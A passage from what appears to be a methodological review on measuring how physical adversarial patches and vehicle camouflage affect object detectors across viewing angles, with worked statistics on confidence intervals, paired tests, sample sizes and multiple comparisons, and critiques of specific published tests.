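Studies that report results by angle do not always vary the same thing. In the angle test of Zhou and colleagues, volunteers turned by up to 90° but rotated the patch back by the same amount, so that it always faced the camera. The patch's success rate was 39.5 percent when the volunteer faced the camera and fell as the volunteer turned. Foreshortening cannot explain that fall, so the test measures the effect of body pose rather than of oblique camera positions.

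Elevation can also change together with distance. The outdoor tests in *AdvSerial* used a surveillance camera 5 metres above the ground and people 5 to 30 metres away. The camera looked down at 45° on the nearest people and at about 9.5° on the farthest, so every steep view was also a close one. To separate the effects of elevation and distance, a tester has to change the camera's height as well as the person's position.

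### An early test of seven angles

By 2021, several groups had noticed that attacks on person detectors weakened as the viewing angle grew, and *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) cites three such studies. *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting* (Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues, 2021) focuses on viewing angle and reports clean and patched recall for each view.

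The researchers took 252 photographs of 18 people, from seven angles and two distances. They digitally pasted a patch onto each person in the frontal photographs and used a geometric transformation to calculate its appearance from the other six angles. The detector, YOLOv2, found everyone in the clean photographs at every angle, so the patch caused all of the drop in recall below 100 percent. They optimised one patch on frontal photographs alone and a second on photographs from the front and from one of the 30° views, shown here as −30°.

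| Angle from the front | −85° | −60° | −30° | 0° | 30° | 60° | 85° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, first patch | 71% | 75% | 92% | 39% | 93% | 93% | 83% |
| Recall, second patch | 65% | 72% | 100% | 28% | 96% | 82% | 83% |

The first patch reduced recall by 61 points at the front, 7 or 8 points at 30°, and 17 to 29 points at 85°. Foreshortening alone doesn't explain these results. It would predict a modest loss of effect at 30°, where the patch still had 87 percent of its width, and almost no effect at 85°, where only a sliver of the patch should remain. The second patch had no measurable effect at −30°, even though the researchers had used that view to optimise it.

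With at most 36 photographs per angle, detecting one more or one fewer person changes recall by about 3 points. Chance could therefore explain some of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain the collapse between 0° and 30°. The larger drops at 85° may come from how the transformation placed the patch on the body. The test had no random patch to check this, and nobody printed the patches.

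These results are also a reason to look at left and right views separately before averaging them. At 60° from the front, the first patch lowered recall by 25 points on one side and 7 on the other. People carry bags or raise one arm, and light often comes from one side, so even a symmetrical patch can have different effects on the two sides.

### How densely studies sample angles

Ji and colleagues ran the densest azimuth sweep digitally, using one-degree steps from −90° to 90° to produce 180 images of each false stop sign. They lacked the resources to repeat this with printed patches, so they photographed 25 patches per method at one fixed distance from 15 angles (−70° to 70° in 10° steps).

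Other physical tests cover a much narrower range. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* describes a test of people wearing a 24 cm × 24 cm patch at angles of −30°, 0° and 30° and distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The researchers ran 20 trials for each combination of angle and distance and concluded that the patch tolerates common changes of pose and viewpoint. Their test supports this only up to 30°, where foreshortening is still slight, and at distances much shorter than most surveillance cameras work at.

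*Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) reports attack success rates for a vehicle at five angles. The rate was 93.5 percent from the front, 86.5 and 85 percent at 15° to either side, and 81.5 and 80.5 percent at 30°. The patch still worked well at 30°, the widest angle tested, so the angle at which it fails is unknown.

The range of angles tested affects a patch's average success rate even if the patch's behaviour does not change. Suppose a patch succeeds in every image up to 60° from the front and in none beyond that. The table shows the average it would have with the angles used in different tests.

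| Angles tested | Test with these angles | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| −30°, 0°, 30° | *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches* | 100% |
| −70° to 70°, every 10° | Ji and colleagues, printed patches | 87% |
| −90° to 90°, every 1° | Ji and colleagues, digital patches | 67% |
| Full circle, every 2° | Liang and colleagues (2025), camouflaged car | 34% |

Averages over different ranges of angles are therefore hard to compare. The method from Ji and colleagues that did best in the physical test averaged 65.86 percent there with printed patches, but only 32.51 percent in the digital test. The physical test left out the widest angles, which could explain part of the gap. Even if the printed patches had also been tested at 80° and 90° on both sides and had failed every time, they would have averaged 52 percent, so the other 19 or so points must have another cause, such as the different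 scenes or the choice of patches.

### Gaps, bins and hand-picked angles

The spacing between tested angles limits how precisely a tester can say where a patch stops working. In the 2021 test, the first patch lost most of its effect between 0° and 30°, but the loss could have come at 5° or at 25°. A person who turned 10° would be plainly visible to the detector in the first case and still well hidden in the second. To tell these cases apart, the tester would need photographs at angles in between, such as 10° and 20°, rather than more at 0° and 30°.

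Starting with a coarse, even sweep is safer than choosing the spacing of angles from foreshortening alone. The sweep shows where recall changes quickly, and the tester can then take a fresh, denser set of photographs there. Foreshortening alone would favour closer spacing towards the sides, since a flat patch loses the first tenth of its apparent width over 26° and each later tenth over 6° to 11°, but the 2021 results changed most near the front. Ji and colleagues write that the best density and distribution of angles remain unexplored, although they are referring to the angles used to optimise a patch.

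A wide view bin contains more images than a narrow one but can hide a change within it. *AdvSerial* uses 10° bins, which are narrow enough to reveal the weak spot near the overhead view. An average over all 18 bins would have been about 90 percent or higher and, reported alone, would have hidden the weak spot.

Some testers choose views at random. *VIPA* (2026), which presents an attack that projects a pattern onto a scene, photographed all the competing patterns from each of a set of random positions in front of the scene. It located each camera by reconstructing the scene in 3D from photographs, and for an example scene it lists the distance and both angles of all 20 views. This is good practice because the designer cannot favour convenient angles and readers can check which views the test covered.

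However, random views can leave gaps. If 20 azimuths are chosen at random between −90° and 90°, at least one of the nine 20-degree bins will be empty 64 percent of the time. Choosing a random angle within each bin avoids this and still prevents the tester from picking the exact angles.

Hand-picked angles can make a patch look more robust than it is. In their abstract, Hoory and colleagues report a success rate of up to 90 percent over a wide range of angles. That figure matches the result of their test from the car's left side. In the test that covered a full quarter-circle, the best success rate was 80 percent, which better summarizes wide-angle performance.

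Testing only at the angles used to optimise a patch causes a similar problem. When Ji and colleagues optimised a patch's pixels directly at a set of angles, the patch worked well at those angles and poorly at others. A test should therefore include angles between and beyond those used in the optimisation. It should extend outwards until the patch does no better than a control, or until it has covered every view that occurs in use. Adding views also raises the chance that one will show a large drop in recall by luck, so the tester has to allow for the number of comparisons.

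### Camouflaged cars at different elevations

Patterns that cover a whole car avoid some of the problems of a flat patch, because some part of the pattern faces the camera from every side. Researchers test these patterns with images taken all around the car at several elevations. The camouflage study by Liang and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA, with eight elevations from 0° to 60° and an image every 2° around the car. The table shows AP for the detector YOLOv3 with normal paint and with two earlier patterns, FCA and DTA. Most of the AP figures for the two patterns equal a whole number of images divided by 181, so AP behaves much like recall here.

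| Elevation | Normal paint | FCA | DTA | Drop with FCA | Drop with DTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.6 | 93.4 | 76.8 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 5° | 99.2 | 73.5 | 64.1 | 25.8 | 35.1 |
| 10° | 99.6 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 35.5 | 39.3 |
| 15° | 98.2 | 65.8 | 72.4 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| 20° | 99.8 | 70.2 | 82.9 | 29.6 | 16.9 |
| 30° | 96.2 | 39.8 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 39.3 |
| 45° | 85.4 | 10.5 | 22.1 | 74.9 | 63.3 |
| 60° | 45.3 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 42.0 | 44.8 |

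The researchers conclude that cars are harder to attack from low elevations, and suggest that the uncovered tyres, which are visible from low angles, help the detector recognise the car. The drops in AP from normal paint to camouflage at the same view support the first claim up to 45°. With FCA, AP was 93.4 percent at ground level and 39.8 percent at 30°, while AP with normal paint stayed above 96 percent at both.

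The 60° row is weaker evidence because the detector had trouble even with the normally painted car. Both patterns had their lowest AP at 60°, but the drop from the normally painted car was larger at 45°. The tyre explanation is plausible but untested, and it does not explain why DTA had less effect at 20° than at 10°. Repeating the low views with the tyres covered would test it directly.

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range in its simulated test, with ten elevations from 0° to 90°, an image every 20° around the car, four distances and six types of weather. This gave 4,320 images per pattern. At 90° the camera is directly above the car, and moving it around the car only rotates the picture. An average over all images therefore gives a tenth of its weight to nearly the same view.

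Their physical test used a 1:24 scale model car and only two elevations, 30° and 60°. It left out the low angles from which other drivers see a car, where attacks were hardest in the earlier study. On cars with normal paint, YOLOv3 scored an AP of 0.91 in the physical test and 0.53 in the simulated one. The simulated test included overhead views and difficult weather, so this gap does not show that real cars are easier to detect than simulated ones.

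### Four ways to summarise many views

A tester who has a recall drop for each view can average them:

average drop = sum over views of w(v) × [C(v) − P(v)]

where C(v) and P(v) are clean and patched recall at view v, and the weights w(v) add up to 1. Ji and colleagues define their angle-aware attack success rate in a similar way, as a weighted average of the success rate over all angles. They leave the weights open so that testers can adapt the measure to different settings.

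Weighting every tested view equally suits a researcher who wants to compare patches on a common set of views without a particular camera in mind. The average still depends on which views are in the set. Five of the eight elevations in the camouflage study lie between 0° and 20°, so low views dominate. The mean drop for FCA is 38 points if each tested elevation counts equally, but about 47 points if each degree from 0° to 60° counts equally, with linear interpolation between tested elevations.

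Someone who operates a particular camera needs weights that reflect how often each view occurs. Suppose a car with a front camera approaches a stop sign that stands 3 metres to the side of its path. The sign is less than 6° off-centre at 30 metres, about 17° at 10 metres and 45° at 3 metres. If the car drives at a steady speed from 50 to 3 metres away, it spends 85 percent of the time at angles below 17°. A patch that works only near the front would be a serious threat to this car, but an equal-weight average from −90° to 90° would make it look weak. A safety engineer might also give the early views extra weight because the car needs time to brake.

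Different weights can reverse the ranking of two patterns. The table applies simple weights to the elevation results, counting the elevations in each row equally.

| Camera | Elevations used | Average drop with FCA | Average drop with DTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular use | All eight | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| On another car | 0°, 5° | 15.0 | 28.0 |
| On a roadside pole | 15°, 20°, 30° | 39.5 | 27.4 |
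| On a drone | 45°, 60° | 58.5 | 54.0 |

FCA is slightly stronger on the equal-weight average, but DTA is almost twice as strong against a camera on another car. Anyone with the full table can apply their own weights.

A defender who expects an attacker to choose the most favourable position needs the view with the largest recall drop. For both patterns this is 45°, where recall drops by 75 points for FCA and 63 for DTA. Averaging across views hides such peaks. Lou and colleagues make a similar point about designing patches, arguing that optimising for average performance leaves some views where the camouflage fails, and they concentrate their search on those views. As with any view picked for its result, the defender should photograph the worst one again before relying on its figure.

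Tarchoun and colleagues point out that if several cameras watch the same place and an alarm from any one of them is enough, an attacker must defeat them all. The patch can then be no more effective than it is from its worst angle. In their seven-angle test, the first patch hid 61 percent of people from the front and 7 or 8 percent from 30° to the side. With one camera at each of these two angles, at most 8 percent of people would be hidden from both.

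The range of angles over which a patch works is the most useful summary for someone deciding where to put a second camera. To measure it, the tester must choose in advance the minimum drop that counts as working. With a minimum of 25 points, FCA works at every tested elevation from 5° to 60°, while DTA's range has a gap at 20°. With a minimum of 30 points, FCA also has a gap at 20°, where its drop was 29.6. The tester should report the minimum, the spacing between angles, and any gaps, as well as the outer limits of the range.

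### Pooling images from different views

Pooling means adding up detections from all views before calculating recall. It is simpler than averaging per-view results, but if the clean and patched images come from different mixes of views, their recall can differ even when the patch has no effect.

Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of objects from the front and 50 percent from the side, with or without the patch. Suppose also that the tester takes most of the clean images from the front and most of the patched images from the side.

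| View | Clean images | Detected | Patched images | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Side | 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 100 | 58 |

Pooled recall falls from 0.82 to 0.58, a drop of 24 points, even though the patch has no effect. Taking ten times as many photographs in the same proportions across angles would give the same drop and make it look more certain.

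The error has a simple formula. If c(v) and p(v) are the shares of clean and patched images that come from view v, then

pooled drop = sum of p(v) × [C(v) − P(v)] + sum of [c(v) − p(v)] × C(v)

The first sum is a proper weighted average of the recall drops, which is zero in this example. The second depends only on clean recall and the mismatch in views, and here it is 0.6 × 0.90 − 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.24.

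Pooling results across viewing angles can also hide the effect of a patch that works. Suppose the patch lowers recall from 0.90 to 0.70 at the front view and from 0.50 to 0.30 at the side view. If the tester takes 20 front and 80 side images without the patch, then 80 front and 20 side images with it, pooled recall rises from 0.58 to 0.62, and the patch appears to help the detector.

Calculating the recall drop at each view and then averaging the drops with one set of weights removes the error. In the first example, equal weights give an average recall of 0.70 both with and without the patch. Using matched pairs prevents the error from the start.

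Testers can unintentionally end up with more images from some angles than others, for example by discarding blurred images, running out of daylight, or moving the camera faster past one side of the object. Hoory and colleagues pooled all the frames of each video, so a patch that worked only from behind the car would have scored higher if more of the frames had been filmed from there. Zhou and colleagues pooled four angles and four distances into one success rate per patch, each based on 1,194 to 1,646 images. They do not say how many images came from each combination of angle and distance, so part of the difference between two patches' success rates could come from differences in that mix.

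Any condition that affects clean recall can cause the same error. In simulated images from *AdvSerial*, all at an elevation of 60°, the miss rate without an adversarial pattern was 5.56 percent on a sunny day and 30.56 percent on a clear night. If a tester took a larger share of the patched images than of the clean images at night, some misses caused by darkness would be attributed to the pattern.

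## How many images each view needs

A recall drop measured from a few images may be due as much to chance as to the patch. Suppose a detector finds the car in 10 of 10 clean images from one view and in 6 of 10 patched ones. The measured drop is 40 points, but another ten images of each kind could plausibly give 20 or 60. The number of images each view needs depends mainly on how small a drop the tester wants to detect and how many views the test compares.

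The calculations here assume that images are independent, as if each came from a fresh arrangement of object, patch and camera. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of independent images.

### Uncertainty in a single recall

True recall at a view is the share of objects the detector would find in an unlimited number of images taken the same way. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range around the measured recall, calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95 percent of repeated tests. Most textbooks give the normal interval:

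p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the measured recall and n the number of images. This interval fails near 0 and 1 because it estimates the spread from the measured recall itself. For 10 of 10 detections the estimated spread is zero, and the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00, as if ten images had proved the detector perfect. For 9 of 10 it runs from 0.71 to an impossible 1.09.

If true recall is 0.90 and the tester takes ten images, the detector will find all ten objects about 35 percent of the time, and the nominal 95 percent normal interval will then exclude the true value. Overall, the interval contains the true recall in only 65 percent of such tests. Taking more images does not always make the interval more reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that, for a true proportion of 0.5, the normal interval contains the true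 value about 95 percent of the time with 17 observations but only 92 percent with 40.

For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or a very similar Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every possible true recall p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured recall, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from p̂. Solving for p gives

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

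where x is the number of objects detected and z is 1.96. When the detector finds every object, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + 3.84), which is 0.72 for ten images.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated directly from the probability of each possible number of detections. Its lower limit is the true recall at which the detector would have a 2.5 percent chance of finding at least as many objects as it did. Its upper limit is the true recall at which the detector would have a 2.5 percent chance of finding that many or fewer.

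| Detected | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1.00–1.00 | 0.72–1.00 | 0.69–1.00 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.71–1.09 | 0.60–0.98 | 0.55–1.00 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.30–0.90 | 0.31–0.83 | 0.26–0.88 |
| 0 of 10 | 0.00–0.00 | 0.00–0.28 | 0.00–0.31 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.84–0.96 | 0.83–0.94 | 0.82–0.95 |

With ten images and a true recall of 0.90, the Wilson interval contains the true recall 93 percent of the time and the Clopper–Pearson interval 99 percent. Clopper–Pearson never falls below its stated 95 percent, but its intervals are wider, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". The Wilson interval can fall well below 95 percent when true recall is extremely close to 0 or 1. With ten images and a true recall of 0.9825, it contains the true recall only 84 percent of the time. Clean recall from an easy front view can be that high, so Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice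 when someone's safety depends on the confidence limit. The Wilson interval is good enough for most reports.

### Zero detections and the rule of three

A patch that hides the object in all ten patched images looks perfect, but true patched recall could still be well above zero. If it is p, the chance of ten misses in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is 0.26, so with 95 percent one-sided confidence, the detector might still find up to 26 percent of patched objects. (The upper limits in the table are a little higher because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5 percent for error in each direction.)

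The same reasoning gives a shortcut for any number of images. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n images without a detection, true recall could be as high as about 3/n. The approximation is rough for ten images, where it gives 30 percent instead of 26, but close for 30 images, where it gives 10 percent instead of 9.5.

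The rule can also be used in reverse, to find how many images are needed to support a strong claim. To show that patched recall is below 5 percent, a tester needs 59 patched images without a single detection, or 299 to show that it is below 1 percent. The rule also applies to clean images when the detector misses nothing. A detector that finds the object in 30 clean images in a row could still be missing almost one object in ten.

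### Fisher's test and McNemar's test

If the ten clean and ten patched images in the opening example show different cars, they are two separate samples and can be compared with Fisher's exact test. The test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the patch has no effect. In that case, the four misses are equally likely to fall on any four of the 20 images. Of the 4,845 ways to choose four images from 20, 210 use only patched images, which gives a probability of 0.043. Doubling this to include an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.087.

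Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A fall from 10 of 10 to 5 of 10 meets this threshold, with a p-value of 0.033, but a fall to 6 of 10 does not. A detector unaffected by the patch could produce a fall to 6 of 10 fairly often, but that result is not evidence that the patch failed.

McNemar's test is appropriate if the images are matched pairs. It uses only the pairs in which the result changed, which are losses (found when clean, missed when patched) and gains (missed when clean, found when patched). If the patch has no effect, a changed pair is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The example has four losses and no gains. With no effect, four changes would all go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which is the exact p-value. When there are no gains, five losses give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so at least six are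 needed for a p-value below 0.05.

The exact version is very cautious, which makes it more likely to miss real effects. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test find a difference where none exists, using 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. A test at the 5 percent level may do this up to 5 percent of the time, but the exact version averaged 2 percent and never exceeded 3.7 percent. The mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value, never exceeded 5 percent and needed fewer pairs than the exact version to detect a real difference. The asymptotic version, which divides losses minus gains by the square root of their sum and compares the result with 1.96, exceeded 5 percent in 29 percent of scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage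 points.

The table shows how many losses each version needs for significance at the 5 percent level.

| Gains | Exact | Mid-p | Asymptotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

If four images lose their detection when the patch is added and none gain one, the difference is significant at the 0.05 level by the asymptotic version of McNemar's test (p = 0.046), but not by the mid-p version (0.0625) or the exact version (0.125). A tester should therefore choose the version before seeing the results. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version and advise against reporting the exact one. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of methods for evaluating medical AI models, notes that researchers often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples.

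Pairing helps when the detector tends to miss the same difficult cars with and without the patch. It didn't help in the ten-car example because the detector found every clean car. Suppose the detector finds 30 of 40 clean cars and 22 of 40 patched ones. If the images are separate samples, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.10. If they are matched pairs, with nine cars found only without the patch and one found only with it, the exact McNemar test gives 0.021 because nearly all the changes are in one direction.

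### An interval for the recall drop

A p-value does not give the size of the drop, so a report also needs a confidence interval for the drop. For independent samples, Robert Newcombe compared eleven methods and recommended one based on Wilson intervals, according to NCSS's statistical software manual *Two Proportions*. Newcombe (1998) extended this approach to matched pairs in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*.

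Let C and P be clean and patched recall, and let l and u mark the lower and upper Wilson limits of each. The limits for the drop are

lower = (C − P) − √[(C − l(C))² − 2φ(C − l(C))(u(P) − P) + (u(P) − P)²]

upper = (C − P) + √[(P − l(P))² − 2φ(P − l(P))(u(C) − C) + (u(C) − C)²]

For independent samples φ is zero, which removes the middle terms. For matched pairs, φ measures how closely the clean and patched results go together. With a, b, c and d as the four cells of the two-by-two table,

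φ = (ad − bc − n/2) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The tester sets φ to zero if ad − bc is between zero and n/2, or if any of the four sums in the denominator is zero. If ad − bc is negative, the tester leaves out the n/2. The table applies the method to the examples so far, including the 40 parked cars with 14 losses and 2 gains.

| Clean recall | Patched recall | Drop | Interval, separate samples | Interval, matched pairs |
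|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.69 | 0.04 to 0.69 |
| 32 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.09 to 0.48 | 0.11 to 0.46 |
| 30 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 0.20 | −0.01 to 0.39 | 0.05 to 0.34 |

Pairing narrows the interval most in the last row, where the detector missed nine cars both times, but it doesn't always help. In a worked example with 46 patients, PSI AIMS's *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS* finds so little correlation between the two treatments that φ is zero and the paired interval equals the independent one.

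In the first row, the interval just excludes zero, although Fisher's test and the exact McNemar test both found no significant difference. The exact tests are conservative, while Newcombe's method is an approximation. The conflict means that the evidence is borderline, and a tester should report both results. A tester who wants the interval and the test always to agree can use Tango's score interval, which PSI AIMS describes as consistent with McNemar's test.

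Some older methods do badly on patch data because a strong patch often produces no gains. With four losses and no gains in ten pairs, an older "exact" method gives an interval from −0.08 to 0.40. Its upper limit equals the measured drop, although ten pairs are too few to rule out a larger one. Newcombe compared ten methods for matched pairs over 9,100 combinations of sample size and true proportions. The normal interval for the drop contained the true value 85 percent of the time on average, and almost never in the worst case. The method above contained it 97 percent of the time on average and at least 90 percent in every case.

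### Planning the number of images

Power is the probability that a test will find a significant difference if a drop of a given size really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. For separate samples with true recalls C and P and their average m, the number of images per condition is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(C(1 − C) + P(1 − P))]² / (C − P)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to 80 percent power. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.70, m is 0.80 and the formula becomes (1.109 + 0.461)²/0.04, or about 62 clean and 62 patched images. Fisher's test needs somewhat more because of its caution.

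| True clean recall | True patched recall | Images per condition | With Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 199 | 219 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 62 | 72 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 32 | 38 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 20 | 25 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly three to four times as many images. The starting recall matters too. A fall from 0.60 to 0.40 is also 20 points but requires 97 images per condition, because recall varies most from sample to sample when it is near one half.

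With only ten images per condition, Fisher's test would detect the fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.70 about 6 percent of the time. An observed drop must be at least 50 points to reach significance in a test this small, so whenever the true drop of 20 points was detected, it would be reported as 50 or more. Researchers who run small tests and report only significant results therefore exaggerate the strength of patches, even if every photograph is genuine.

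Matched pairs can reduce the number. If a pair is a loss with probability L and a gain with probability G, the number of pairs is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(L + G) + 0.84 × √(L + G − (L − G)²)]² / (L − G)²

For the same fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.70, this gives 65 pairs if clean and patched misses are unrelated, 45 if only 2 percent of pairs are gains (the detector misses the clean object but finds the patched one), and 37 if there are no gains. The tester rarely knows the share of gains in advance, so it is safer to plan for unrelated misses.

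Measuring the effect of the pattern alone, against a control patch, can require far more images than measuring the total drop. In the earlier invented example with a front and a side view, recall at the front was 0.85 with a blank control and 0.35 with the patch, and detecting that difference would take about 14 images per condition. At the side, recall was 0.55 and 0.50, and detecting the difference would take nearly 1,600. A test with 50 images per condition could show that the pattern works from the front, but not whether it adds anything from the side. Comparing the drops at two views also takes many images. If a patch lowers recall from 0.95 to 0.65 at one view and from 0.60 to 0.50 at another, showing that the drops differ takes about 150 images per condition at each view.

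The tester should plan for the smallest drop in recall that would matter to the people relying on the detector. Planning for the drop seen in a pilot is risky. If a pilot suggests a fall from 0.90 to 0.50, the tester will plan for 20 images per condition, but if the true fall is only to 0.70, the test will have about 35 percent power. A tester who wants to measure the drop, not just detect it, can plan for precision. For true recalls of 0.90 and 0.70, estimating the drop to within 10 percentage points takes about 116 images per condition.

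Few physical tests support conclusions about individual views because doing so takes so many images. Twelve views with 62 clean and 62 patched images each would require 1,488 photographs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* used 540 frames for 30 printed patches, an average of 18 per patch. Dividing these among five light levels and three distances leaves about one frame per patch for each combination, even before any division by angle, which is far too few to describe one patch at one view. Averages over all 30 patches are more informative. If the frames were divided equally among the distances, each distance had 180, enough to estimate recall to within about 7 points, assuming the frames are independent.

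### Testing many views

Testing more views raises the chance of at least one false finding. Suppose a patch has no effect at any of 12 views, and the tester runs a separate test at each with a 5 percent chance of a false finding. The chance of at least one false finding is then 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Reporting only the significant view would wrongly suggest that the patch works at that angle.

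The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 12 views, a p-value has to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. This keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5 percent, whether or not the views are independent. But detecting a fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.70 then takes about 109 images per condition instead of 62. A view with no gains would need nine losses instead of six to be significant under the exact McNemar test.

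Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and finds at least as many real effects. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10 and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives a weaker guarantee, keeping the expected share of findings that are false below 5 percent. The tester compares the kth smallest p-value with k × 0.05/12 and accepts every view up to the last one that passes. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.0044, 0.012, 0.014 and 0.030, and the other seven are above 0.1. The tester would accept one view under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for promising angles to photograph again, and the other two suit a final claim that the patch works at particular views.

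A tester can avoid most of these extra images by naming one primary view before taking any photographs, such as the position of the camera the patch is meant to defeat. The tester can then use the ordinary 5 percent significance level at that view and take most of the images there. The report should label results from the other views as exploratory. The tester has to publish the choice of primary view, or at least date it, because readers otherwise can't tell whether it was chosen in advance or for its result.

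The right correction also depends on the claim. A claim that a patch works at all 12 views needs no correction, because all 12 tests must succeed to support it. But if each test has 80 percent power and the results are independent, the chance that all 12 succeed is 0.8¹², or about 7 percent, even if the patch works at every view. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 127 images per condition at each view, if the patch lowers recall from 0.90 to 0.70.

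A tester can fit one model to all the images instead of analysing each view separately. A common choice is logistic regression, which predicts the odds of detection (the probability of a hit divided by the probability of a miss) from the view, the presence of the patch, and an interaction that lets the patch's effect differ between views. Without the interaction, the model assumes that the patch multiplies the odds by the same factor at every view, but recall can still drop by different amounts. If the patch divides the odds by six, for example, recall falls from 0.95 to 0.76 at an easy view and from 0.60 to 0.20 at a harder one. The tester therefore still needs to convert the results back into recall at each view.

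A hierarchical model goes further and lets the views share information. It estimates how much the true drops vary between views, then moves each view's measured drop towards the average, and moves it furthest where the data are weakest. In a simple version, the weight on a view's own result is

weight = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the typical variation in true drops between views and s is the standard error of the measured drop. Suppose the average drop is 20 points, τ is 10 points, and one view shows a drop of 50. With ten images per condition, s is about 17 points and the weight is 0.25, so the model's estimate for that view is 27.5 points. With 62 images per condition the weight is 0.67, and the estimate is about 40. The model thus tempers lucky results without ignoring them, which makes false findings less likely at individual views.

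Sharing information between views works badly when one view is unlike the others. In the seven-angle test by Tarchoun and colleagues, the drop was 61 points at the front but only 7 or 8 points at 30°. A model that assumes the effect changes smoothly with angle would understate the patch's effect at the front and overstate it at 30°. A report that uses such a model should still list the raw counts for each view.

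### Two small physical tests from 2026

The bottle-patch pilot by MohajerAnsari and colleagues consists of four photographs, each taken under a different condition. Two show the original bottle, one from straight ahead at 40 centimetres and the other from 10° to the side at 50 centimetres. The other two show new bottles from straight ahead at 54 centimetres. According to the paper's abstract, the pilot shows "transfer across unseen physical objects and viewpoints".

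With one image per condition, a single miss is compatible with a true miss rate from 0.21 to 1.00 by the Wilson interval. Pooling the four photographs gives an interval of 0.51 to 1.00 if all of them count as misses, or 0.15 to 0.85 if only the two with a wrong label do. In the other two, which show the new bottles, the detector still reported a bottle but put the box in the wrong place. The only evidence for transfer to unseen objects is therefore these two misplaced boxes, and the only evidence for transfer across viewpoints is one photograph taken 10° to the side.

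The paper reports that the detector found the bottle in clean shots with a confidence above 0.90, but not how many clean shots there were. If there were four, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.029 when all four patched photographs count as misses and 0.43 when only two do. The strength of the pilot's statistical evidence therefore depends almost entirely on whether a misplaced box counts as a miss.

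Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) report an attack success rate instead of average precision for the physical test in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. They explain that average precision is unreliable on so few images because a single prediction can change it greatly. They tested camouflage that imitates either a vehicle's immediate surroundings ("image-level") or something typical of the scene, such as trees or buildings ("scene-level"). They projected the camouflage onto 3D-printed models in near darkness and photographed the result. They based the models on images from LINZ, a collection of aerial photographs, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The attack success rate was 100 percent for both strategies on both collections.

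| Collection and strategy | Images suppressed | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| LINZ, scene-level | 5 of 5 | 0.57–1.00 |
| LINZ, image-level | 4 of 4 | 0.51–1.00 |
| COCO, scene-level | 3 of 3 | 0.44–1.00 |
| COCO, image-level | 3 of 3 | 0.44–1.00 |
| All | 15 of 15 | 0.80–1.00 |

Replacing average precision with a success rate doesn't solve the problem of having few images. With three images, one failure would have reduced the rate from 100 to 67 percent. Unlike average precision, a success rate is a proportion with a simple confidence interval, but the supplement doesn't report one. Pooling all 15 images gives a more useful lower limit of 0.80 (0.78 by Clopper–Pearson), but only if the two strategies and two collections have similar true rates.

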